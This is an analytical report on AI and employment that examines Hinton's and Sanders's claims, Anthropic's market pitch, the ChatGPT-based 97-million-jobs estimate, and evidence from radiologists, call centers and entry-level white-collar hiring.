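Anthropic also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In August, Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) observed in *Think people hate AI now?* that mass unemployment from AI had not arrived, so an AI lab can evidently cover its costs for a quarter without it. This is only weak evidence against Hinton because most of the spending is still to come. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion that quarter. At that rate, it would take 28 years to spend the $630 billion it has committed, but the contracts run for far less time.

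### What companies tell investors

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. A company's total addressable market is the revenue it could theoretically earn in a year if it captured its whole market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, explains that Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work AI models could complete, instead of on what customers spend on software.

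Most of the $30 trillion comes from this choice of starting point. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* that the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. Unlike any software market, the world's wages come close to $30 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

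*Anthropic's S-1, Part 2* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the October filing gave a larger figure, valuing the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. The filing described Anthropic's opportunity as expanding that. "Expanding" could mean that people produce more with AI's help, or that AI does the additional work alone. A company about to sell shares to the public also has an obvious reason to avoid the word "replacing".

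Brunicki expects professional investors to treat such a number more as an ambition than a forecast, though small investors may take it at face value. SpaceX claimed a market of $28.5 trillion before its own listing, and Uber once reached $6 trillion by counting the value of every mile people travel by car or public transport. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure nonsense. The company reportedly aims for sales of close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which is half a percent of $40 trillion.

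Still, the pitch supports the milder version of Hinton's claim. Anthropic wants investors to compare its prospects with the world's payroll, which would make no sense if the company expected to sell only better software. But this doesn't show that AI has to replace the people on that payroll for the company to make money.

### Earning the money by helping workers

The 7.4 million salaries in the illustration add up to $592 billion a year, about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's $40 trillion. If AI replaced nobody but made the world's knowledge workers 1.5 percent more productive, and their employers paid half of the gain to AI companies, those companies would receive the same $296 billion. The $1.48 trillion in the last row of the table would require a gain of only 7.4 percent. Hinton's "it can't" is therefore too strong.

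Whether the workers keep their jobs depends on whether anybody wants the extra output. In health care, the exception Hinton makes to his forecast of job losses, people probably do, so an AI company could earn a great deal from making doctors faster without any of them losing their jobs. But if an insurer has a fixed number of claims and its clerks become 7 percent faster, it eventually needs about 7 percent fewer of them. A tool sold to help clerks then reduces their number, even if the insurer dismisses no one and just hires fewer people when others leave.

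So far, employers seem to have bought AI mostly to help their staff. Ma cites a 2025 New York Fed survey in which companies using AI were much more likely to retrain employees than to fire them, though they expected more layoffs later. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year or more, and Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. A very small gain in productivity would justify a bill of that size, but one fifty times larger would be harder to justify without savings on staff or a large increase in sales.

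### Advertising and new products

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It can profit from AI by choosing ads better or keeping people on its apps longer, and neither requires an employer to dismiss anyone. On the assumptions above, Meta would need $58 billion a year in additional revenue for its $145 billion investment to pay off. Excluding Meta lowers the total from 7.4 million salaries to just under 6 million. Alphabet also earns most of its money from ads, so some of its investment could pay off the same way.

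AI investment could also pay off through new products. A drug discovered with AI's help could earn money without replacing any workers. Hinton himself made an exception for chatbot subscriptions, which households mostly pay for from their own budgets. The distinction isn't always clear, since a family that buys a household robot may stop paying a cleaner. Amazon uses its own robots, so part of its investment could pay off through a smaller wage bill without appearing as AI revenue.

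Together these sources could plausibly cover a large part of one year's capital spending. They look much less adequate if the companies keep investing $740 billion every year. In that case, the companies would find it hard to avoid selling AI to employers.

### Competition could pass the gains to consumers

Hinton predicted both unemployment and soaring profits, but AI could replace many workers without making AI companies rich. Anthropic says it keeps about 85 percent of its revenue after paying for the computing that serves paying customers. Parekh says some analysts put the figure in the low 60s when they also count the cost of serving free users and the fees that cloud companies charge. Either margin leaves rivals plenty of room to undercut Anthropic's prices, and Brunicki expects pressure from industry-specific models built on cheap open-source systems.

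If competition forced the price of AI labor down from $40,000 to $4,000, replacing 7.4 million workers would bring in less than $30 billion a year, a tenth of the $296 billion the investment needs. AI would have to replace 74 million workers to bring in the full amount. Employers would save $76,000 on each job, and if they also competed with one another, much of that saving would reach consumers as lower prices. The displaced workers would benefit only from those lower prices.

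This objection weakens Sanders's version of the claim more than Hinton's. If competition works well, the billionaires who paid for the data centers may get only a small part of the gains, although they may also own shares in the companies that buy AI.

### The investment may lose money

The companies may also have misjudged. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), by the investment advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, calculates what buyers would earn over ten years if they paid $2 trillion for Anthropic, the price reported in the press in late October. The return depends heavily on the next year. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, revenue comes to about $82 billion and buyers earn 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than the roughly 5 percent they could get from a US Treasury bond. If revenue reaches $193 billion, they earn 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year.

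A crash in AI valuations would have a precedent in the dot-com bust. Nolan recalls that in October 1999, 199 internet companies had a combined market value of $450 billion, about 21 times their sales of $21 billion. A $2 trillion price for Anthropic would be about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. However, the internet companies were losing a combined $6.2 billion, while Anthropic has begun to make an operating profit.

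Hinton could still be right if investors lose money, since he said only that the investment can't pay off without replacing workers. But their losses wouldn't necessarily protect anyone's job. After the dot-com crash, the new owners of bankrupt companies' fiber-optic cable sold capacity cheaply. Buyers of a failed AI company's data centers could similarly charge less for AI labor because they wouldn't have to recover the original cost.

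## Sanders's estimate that AI could replace 97 million American jobs

Sanders has used an estimate that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Hinton's argument doesn't include a number or a timeframe. The estimate comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which Sanders released on 6 October 2025. His minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote it and produced the estimate with help from ChatGPT.

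### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks people do in each occupation. They then took five steps:

1. They began with 867 occupations and kept the 774 that had detailed task lists. These contain 15,638 tasks, of which 11,905 are core to the job and 3,733 are supplemental.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, whether technology could automate each task in the next ten years. The possible answers were no, yes with a human in the loop, partially, and fully. The question covered robots and other machines as well as software.
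3. They combined the answers into one automation score per occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results for all occupations.

The table shows seven of the twenty occupations with the largest predicted losses. The staff don't list the number of workers in each occupation, but dividing the jobs replaced by the share replaced gives an approximate figure.

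| Occupation | Workers in 2023 | Share replaced | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.72 million | 89% | 3,310,372 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.97 million | 83% | 2,462,167 |
| Registered nurses | 3.27 million | 40% | 1,309,563 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.20 million | 47% | 1,031,940 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.55 million | 64% | 992,214 |
| Personal care aides | 3.89 million | 25% | 973,098 |
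| Software developers | 1.70 million | 54% | 920,265 |

For fast food workers, the estimate multiplies 3.72 million jobs by 89 percent, the share expected to be lost, to get 3.31 million. A share of 79 percent would lower the loss by about 370,000, to 2.94 million. Lowering the share by ten percentage points in every occupation would reduce the national total by about 17 million, to 80 million, assuming a workforce of 170 million, the figure used in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (Rinehart, 2025). The estimated 97 million jobs are 57 percent of that workforce.

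The staff don't explain how they converted scores into percentages, and the choice of method could change the total much more. Suppose a typical job has ten core tasks, and GPT-4.1 rates three as fully automatable, three as partially automatable, two as automatable with a human in the loop and two as not automatable. If these ratings count as 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, the score is 57 percent, which gives 97 million jobs nationally. If only the fully automatable tasks count, the score is 30 percent and the total is 51 million.

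The staff may also have counted some workers twice. Their figures imply about 3.9 million personal care aides and 3.9 million home health aides, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single employment figure for the two groups, which was just under 4 million in 2023. If the staff used that figure for both, their 97 million total is 1.0 to 1.6 million too high, a small error compared with the others.

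### Whether ChatGPT's ratings are any good

Measuring whether AI can do a task requires trying it or finding employers who already use AI for it. GPT-4.1 instead generated its ratings from the task descriptions, and those ratings reflect the text it was trained on, which includes a great deal of speculation about automation. The staff don't mention checking the ratings against experts' judgments or repeating the questions to see whether the answers changed.

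Sullivan (2025), in *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, doubted that ChatGPT could reliably assess AI's effect on work at the time, let alone ten years later. In Hanna and Bender's podcast episode *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), the researcher Sophie Song asked why the staff hadn't simply talked to workers. Truck drivers, for example, have a large union that would have been happy to help. Drivers could have corrected mistakes about what their job involves, but they can't predict any better than anyone else what AI will be able to do in 2035.

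The ratings could be wrong in either direction. GPT-4.1 rated fast food work 89 percent automatable and software development 54 percent. Since then, AI has advanced much faster at writing software than at working in kitchens, so the figure for developers may well be too low and the figure for fast food workers too high. *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favors new technology, dismissed the forecast partly because language models are "just software" with limits. That reason was already weak, and it is weaker now that AI agents can do so much.

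### Why automating tasks is different from eliminating jobs

Even perfect ratings would measure only exposure, but the staff's total is a number of jobs lost. Hanna and Bender think the staff assumed that if AI can do 40 percent of nurses' tasks, 40 percent of nurses will lose their jobs. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, reads the method the same way, though he says he could be wrong because the description is vague.

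If that is what they did, the assumption fails for jobs where somebody has to be present. A ward with one nurse on duty at night still needs one nurse after AI takes over the paperwork. Sullivan adds that a task that is hard to automate could save a job even if it takes up only a tenth of the worker's time.

The assumption also leaves out demand. When AI makes a service cheaper or faster, customers may want more of it. The number of jobs left is then:

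*jobs left = E × (1 − p) × (1 + g)*

*E* is the number of workers at the start, *p* is the share of the work that AI takes over, and *g* is the growth in how much work customers want done. The staff in effect set *g* to zero. For nurses, that leaves 1.96 million of 3.27 million jobs. If patients wanted 30 percent more nursing, 2.55 million jobs would be left, and the loss would shrink from 1.31 million to about 720,000.

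One of the staff's own examples shows the effect. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expects to cut its operations staff by about 10 percent over five years while the business grows by more than 25 percent. Output per worker would rise by about 40 percent, which would eliminate nearly 30 percent of the jobs if the business did not grow.

But growing demand can save only some of these jobs. To keep every nurse employed after AI takes over 40 percent of the work, demand would have to grow by two thirds, which is conceivable over a long period. To keep every fast food worker after AI takes over 89 percent, customers would have to buy nine times as much fast food. The critics are right that exposure isn't the same as job loss, but where AI really can do nine tenths of the work, most of the jobs will probably go.

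Hinton and the staff also seem to disagree about which jobs are safe. Hinton makes an exception for health care, while the staff estimate that AI could replace 1.3 million nursing jobs and 1.6 million home health aide jobs.

### The jobs missing from the total

The 97 million figure includes only job losses. Sullivan objects that it leaves out new jobs that combine human and AI work, such as training models. ITIF's objection doesn't depend on new occupations. By its analysis, technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. Unemployment still hasn't kept rising, ITIF argues, because people spent the savings on things like insurance and schooling, and occupations in those fields grew.

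The staff answer that a factory worker who loses a job can't learn to code if AI takes the coding job as well. This is close to Hinton's argument at Georgetown, but it fits badly with their own estimate. If AI replaces 57 percent of workers, employers still need people for the other 43 percent of the work, and displaced workers could compete for any growth in it. Hinton's argument is about a time when AI can do everything employers pay for, and GPT-4.1 didn't predict that for 2035.

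### Criticism and the staff's caveats

Economic forecasts based on tasks have a poor record. ITIF compares the staff's work to that of Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF says they ranked most at risk, grew by 16.4 percent between 2013 and 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, ranked safest, fell by 8.9 percent. Two occupations can't discredit a whole ranking, but errors at both ends are a bad sign. (ITIF also claims that the staff ranked tasks by complexity, which doesn't match the method the staff describe.) Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recalls that a small change in method once moved an estimate of this kind from 47 percent to 9 percent.

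Rinehart's other main objection is less convincing. He points out that 4 to 6 million American jobs end every month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be a fifth of normal turnover or less. Hanna replies that the staff are describing permanent losses. Many of the people in Rinehart's figure quit for a better job, and most of the rest find another one.

Layoffs are a fairer comparison. ITIF estimates that around 6 percent of US workers lose their jobs each year through downsizing or closures, which is about 10 million people. Spread evenly over ten years, the staff's forecast would add 9.7 million a year, roughly doubling the rate. That would be a very serious shock even if most of those workers eventually found other jobs.

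The staff were more cautious than their title suggests, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents one potential future in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, omits these caveats. It credits the figures to a "ChatGPT-based model", but presents the 89 percent as the share of fast food workers who "could lose their jobs". It also gives the total as "up to 97 million", which implies the top of a range, although the staff calculated only one number.

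Sanders's staff don't appear to have published a reply to their critics. Sullivan came closest to defending them. He called the number contestable but thought Sanders was right to sound the alarm, because widespread disruption was very likely.

### Other forecasts

Estimates with other methods are mostly much lower, largely because they count different things. The Independent reported in late 2025 that, according to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, AI could replace more than 11 percent of US jobs. That would be about 19 million jobs. But the study measured the share of wages that employers pay for tasks AI could already do, so it too is an estimate of exposure. Its figure is far below 57 percent mainly because it leaves out robots and ten years of further progress. Pethokoukis cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate about a quarter of tasks in rich countries.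 If the staff's 57 percent is a share of tasks treated as a share of workers, treating Goldman's quarter the same way would give more than 42 million American jobs.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, also rated tasks by how far AI could automate them, but Song points out that it concluded AI would change most of the affected jobs rather than replace them. The ILO treated a job with some automatable tasks as one that would change, while the staff appear to have counted it as a fraction of a job lost.

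The World Economic Forum surveyed more than a thousand employers for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. The staff cite its finding that 40 percent of companies plan to reduce their workforce because of AI, but they leave out its totals. The Forum projected that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear, from all causes, not just AI. Employers may be bad at predicting their own hiring, especially for jobs that don't exist yet. Still, the 92 million figure alone would misrepresent the forecast, and the staff's method can estimate only job losses.

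The staff also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. They present the warning as support for their estimate, but it is Amodei's personal judgment and has no published method. In a labor force of 170 million, 20 percent unemployment would be 34 million people, about a third of the staff's 97 million. The two figures are compatible only if most displaced workers find other jobs, or if most of the losses come after the period Amodei describes.

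It is too early to test any of these forecasts against employment data, which so far show effects on particular occupations and on hiring, but not job losses on this scale.

### How Sanders has used the figure

Sanders's office repeated the figure of "nearly 100 million" jobs in its advisory for the Georgetown event with Hinton in November 2025. Three months later, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech* (Gairola, 2026) covered Sanders's Senate floor speech under a subheading with the same number.

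Sanders has also used a less precise figure. At Stanford in 2026, he told students about forecasts that tens of millions of people, including truck drivers and fast food workers, could lose their jobs within ten years (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *'Slow this thing down'*). In September 2026, he again warned of "tens of millions" of job losses in a speech at Riverside Church in New York (Puri, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'*).

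Sanders had already written "tens of millions" in his Fox News piece on the day the staff's estimate came out, so this wording is not necessarily a retreat from 97 million. The phrase covers anything from 20 million to 97 million, which makes it easier to defend than the estimate and much harder to prove wrong.

Hinton doesn't appear to have endorsed the 97 million figure or any other total. He predicts "massive unemployment" but gives no number. On CNN in December 2025, he predicted that AI would become able to "replace many other jobs" in 2026, again without a number (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). He had told Sanders at Georgetown that nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years, the period the staff's estimate covers.

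## What has happened to radiologists, call center workers and white-collar hiring

Hinton has named two occupations whose work he expects AI to take over. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, and at Georgetown he gave the example of call center workers. The number of radiologists has grown since 2016, while call center employment worldwide has been falling since the end of 2023. US unemployment is low, but employers have slowed their hiring of office workers, especially young ones. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown is due to AI.

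### The radiology forecast

At a 2016 machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "just completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he allowed that it might take ten. (Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.) He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

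Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists turned out badly. A US radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored him and started in 2017 would have qualified around 2022, when the profession was growing. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400. *crux research graph*, a weaker source because it is an unsigned set of research notes, lists 38,306 practicing radiologists nationally in 2022, 12 percent more than in 2010, and a record 1,478 training positions in 2026. At 1,478 trainees a year, a five-year halt in training would have left the country about 7,400 radiologists short, nearly a fifth of the 2022 total.

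Pay has risen too, which suggests that hospitals are competing for radiologists. The same notes put average pay at about $571,000. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025, put it at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. The two figures probably come from different surveys.

Hinton conceded part of this in a 2025 email to The New York Times. He said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI together to read most medical images within a few years, which would make radiologists much more efficient. This is a much weaker claim than the original, and if hospitals still need radiologists to work alongside the software, they also need to train some.

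### Why better image reading did not remove the job

Besides reading scans, radiologists discuss results with other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, supervise the scanning and carry out procedures such as biopsies. A study of three Vancouver hospitals, published in 2013, found that radiologists spent only about 36 percent of their working time interpreting images.

Demand has also grown. *crux research graph* puts the rise in caseload between 2018 and 2025 at 25 percent. If the total amount of radiology work grows by that much and AI does half of the image reading, which is 18 percent of the work, hospitals would need 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.03 times as many radiologists as before. If AI did all of the reading, they would need 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80 times as many, a loss of one job in five. Software that reads scans faster may itself raise demand, since doctors order more scans when results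 come back sooner.

Liability is another reason hospitals still have to pay radiologists, even when the software is excellent. By the end of 2025, US regulators had cleared 1,104 AI devices, according to the same notes, and all of them assist a doctor rather than work alone. A radiologist still signs the report and answers for mistakes. This is a rule about who may do the work, and we can infer little from it about what the software can do. Lawmakers and insurers could change the rule, and a radiologist who only had to check and sign could get through many more scans a day.

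Radiology shows how a correct prediction about technology can lead to a wrong prediction about jobs. It is much weaker evidence against Hinton's Georgetown claim about AI that can do all of a person's work. Radiologists are also unusually well protected, because they are licensed, their mistakes can kill, and an aging population needs more of their work. Call center workers have none of these protections, so they are a better test.

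### Call center employment

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

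The timing alone is weak evidence that chatbots were the cause, so Revelio also compared call centers with other office and administrative work in the same middle-income countries. The two moved together before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Afterwards call centers stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing. A general slump in those countries would have hurt both. The comparison can't rule out causes specific to customer service, such as better self-service apps, but they would need to have taken effect at about the same time as the chatbots.

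Revelio's figures on where people went next bear on Hinton's claim that displaced workers will have no other jobs to go to. Most of the people Revelio could follow did find work, but often worse work. In the middle-income countries, half of those who moved took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get the most from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. The figures cover only those who moved, so they don't show how many found no work.

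A 5.3 percent fall also doesn't require many dismissals. The news story *AI shakes up the call center industry* cites a McKinsey estimate that roughly half of customer service agents leave within about a year. A call center with 100 agents that loses 50 a year can shrink by 5 percent by hiring only 45 replacements. The people who would have got the other five jobs lose out, and they may never know that AI was involved.

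### Growth in the Philippines

The Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced customer service, seems to be an exception. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI would leave customer support "totally gone", but the country's outsourcing industry was still growing in August 2026 (Sellers 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Employment in Philippine call centers nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of those nine years came before ChatGPT, so this growth is only weak evidence about AI's effect.

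The Philippine figures and Revelio's can both be right. Outsource Accelerator notes that big American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home over the same period. If some of that work moved to the Philippines, the country could gain jobs while the world lost them. But offshoring can't explain Revelio's global figure, because moving a job between countries doesn't change the global total.

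Economists have suggested ways AI might help the Philippines. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when software helps with language. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings had raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, and other economists expect cheaper service to increase demand for it. Others in Fortune's article thought call center jobs were safe because AI wasn't good enough yet. That reason will get weaker as AI improves, and Harrington's may too, since software that helps workers with language could eventually take the calls itself.

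### What happened when support agents got an AI assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, describes the best-known experiment on AI and customer support, which predates ChatGPT. It covered about 5,000 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software by text chat. In 2020 and 2021 the company gradually gave agents a tool, based on an early OpenAI model, that read each conversation and suggested replies. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

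Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. Beginners and weaker agents improved by 34 percent, while the best agents hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. This is probably because the model had learned from thousands of past chats what good agents write, and the tool made this available to the other agents.

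The study measured agents' output per hour, not how many agents the company needed. People often cite it as evidence that AI helps workers instead of replacing them, and the tool did help these agents. But if the number of customer problems had stayed the same, 88 agents with the tool could have done the work of 100 without it. Whether the company keeps the other 12 jobs depends on whether customers ask for more help.

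*where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they will have nowhere to go. It rejects the lump-of-labor objection, that the amount of work isn't fixed, in this case because "there really is a lump of calls to answer": people call because something has gone wrong, not because calling is cheap. This is mostly right, although with shorter waits, some people who now give up would call. The post estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and will cost pennies when AI does.

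### Deployments since the experiment

Companies have since moved from tools that help agents to AI that answers customers directly. *AI shakes up the call center industry* describes AI taking over routine calls and leaving people the harder ones. The story's forecasts of call center job losses over the next decade range from a few percent to half. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 its chief executive said that quality had suffered and that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. The LessWrong post mentions other companies that dismissed agents and soon rehired them.

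These reversals are now much less useful as evidence, because the companies were using far weaker systems than those on sale in late 2026. Large operators now tell their investors to expect savings. TP, one of the biggest, is aiming to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a program that combines AI with other cost cutting, according to Revelio. The chief executive of its rival TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. Employment has so far fallen much less than that. Hinton has so far been right that call center jobs would decline, but nobody yet knows by how much.

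### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, looked for a similar decline in American office work overall. Their November 2026 report, which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarized in *1m+ missing jobs*, extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the US would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer.

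White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline makes up nearly half of the gap, and the other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if the old growth had continued. For the most part, according to the researchers, employers stopped hiring people rather than laying them off.

The report also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent lower in the year to June 2026 than its average since 2021. Across the wider economy, the share hardly changed. This supports the idea that AI is involved, but the drop is small.

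The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumption that white-collar employment would have followed its old trend without AI. Employment could have leveled off for many other reasons, including a smaller supply of workers. The researchers say AI may not explain the whole gap, and they mention higher interest rates and the correction of pandemic overhiring. They compare employment with its past trend, not with employment among similar workers unaffected by AI, so they can't separate these causes.

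### Young workers in exposed occupations

A stronger design compares workers of the same age whose jobs differ in exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* using monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the US. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in more exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and pay changed much less than employment.

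The 16 percent figure takes into account what was happening at each employer. If a bank stopped hiring young programmers and young branch staff alike in 2023 because interest rates had gone up, the freeze would not affect the result. The study measures only the extra fall among the programmers, beyond any fall among the branch staff. The result also held when the economists left out technology companies, and when they left out jobs that people can do remotely.

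The economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on 12 August 2026, with data up to June. A summary in Chinese by 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, gives the main results. The employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their less exposed peers grew from about 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. These figures use a simpler measure than the earlier 16 percent, so they aren't directly comparable with it. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

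The 19 percent gap compares employment of young workers in exposed jobs with that in less exposed jobs, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. If a company started with 100 young workers in each group and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would leave 89 in the exposed group. The company could have reached that number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing 11 people who left or turned 26.

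The update lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education. Some of the difference between the groups began before AI tools were in wide use. ADP's clients show a larger gap than some national surveys. And once the economists adjust for each company's overall hiring, the result now depends more on which statistical model they use. The study is still the most detailed evidence that AI is hurting a group of American workers, but the 19 percent figure does not isolate AI's effect.

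Brynjolfsson and Nela Richardson of ADP have set up a live dashboard to track entry-level work, which may show whether the problems there spread to older workers, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'It's not going away'*. There are already some signs of this. A report covered by Gibson (2026) in *AI and employment* found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations were falling even for jobs that require several years' experience. According to the South Korean news site Newsway, the slowdown that Goldman Sachs found in exposed industries extends beyond the US to countries including Germany and Australia, though it is clearest in call centers and entry-level jobs.

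### Evidence from recent graduates

The best study with a more reassuring conclusion is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They used data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They chose the summer because many new graduates are looking for work then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for the effects to show.

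Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. If AI were shutting graduates out of their first jobs, unemployment among recent graduates should have risen relative to both groups. They found no statistically significant rise. Including people who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly in 2026 either.

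*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper from the same month, compared graduates by major and found a different result. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change. But that graduate lowers earnings in the Census data and is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also average over all graduates. If a quarter of them had highly exposed majors and employment in that quarter fell by 5 points, the average would fall by only 1.25 points, which a household survey could easily miss. Their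 study is good evidence against a sharp rise in graduate unemployment, but not against a modest loss of good first jobs.

AI might also reduce pay without reducing employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In occupations with heavy use, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

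If they are right, employers are taking the gains from AI while their staff keep their jobs, which is closer to Sanders's complaint about who profits than to Hinton's forecast of unemployment. But the result is doubtful. It contradicts the payroll study, which found changes in employment and little change in pay. The effect is also largest among service workers, at 24.3 percent, and absent among top earners. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, and a return to normal growth could produce a similar pattern.

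### Other causes of weak hiring

Core white-collar industries, such as finance and professional services, have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and few employers could have reorganized around a chatbot that quickly, so something other than AI must have started the decline. Interest rates had been rising steeply since March of that year. They are still high, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) lists them, along with inflation, among the reasons employers may be holding back.

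Interest rates explain the gap among young workers less convincingly. They would have to hurt young programmers more than young people in other jobs at the same company, and hardly hurt older programmers at all. Companies can cut recruitment more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff, which could explain the difference by age, but not why the jobs most exposed to AI suffered most.

Pandemic overhiring probably explains part of the early decline, especially at technology companies, which recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022. Its effect should fade, but the gap among young workers was still growing in 2026. That growth doesn't prove that AI's effect is getting stronger. Workers hired at 22 leave the 22-to-25 group within four years, so a single large cut in recruitment keeps shrinking the group for years.

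The evidence on offshoring is mixed. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether people in an occupation could work remotely, and employers can move remote work abroad more easily than other work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap even after leaving out remote jobs. AI and offshoring also aren't entirely separate causes. If translation software lets a worker in Manila take over a job from one in Ohio, the Ohio worker has lost the job partly because of AI.

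AI is probably responsible for some of the weakness in young people's hiring, because it explains why jobs exposed to AI fared worse than others at the same companies. The case that AI accounts for the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is much weaker.

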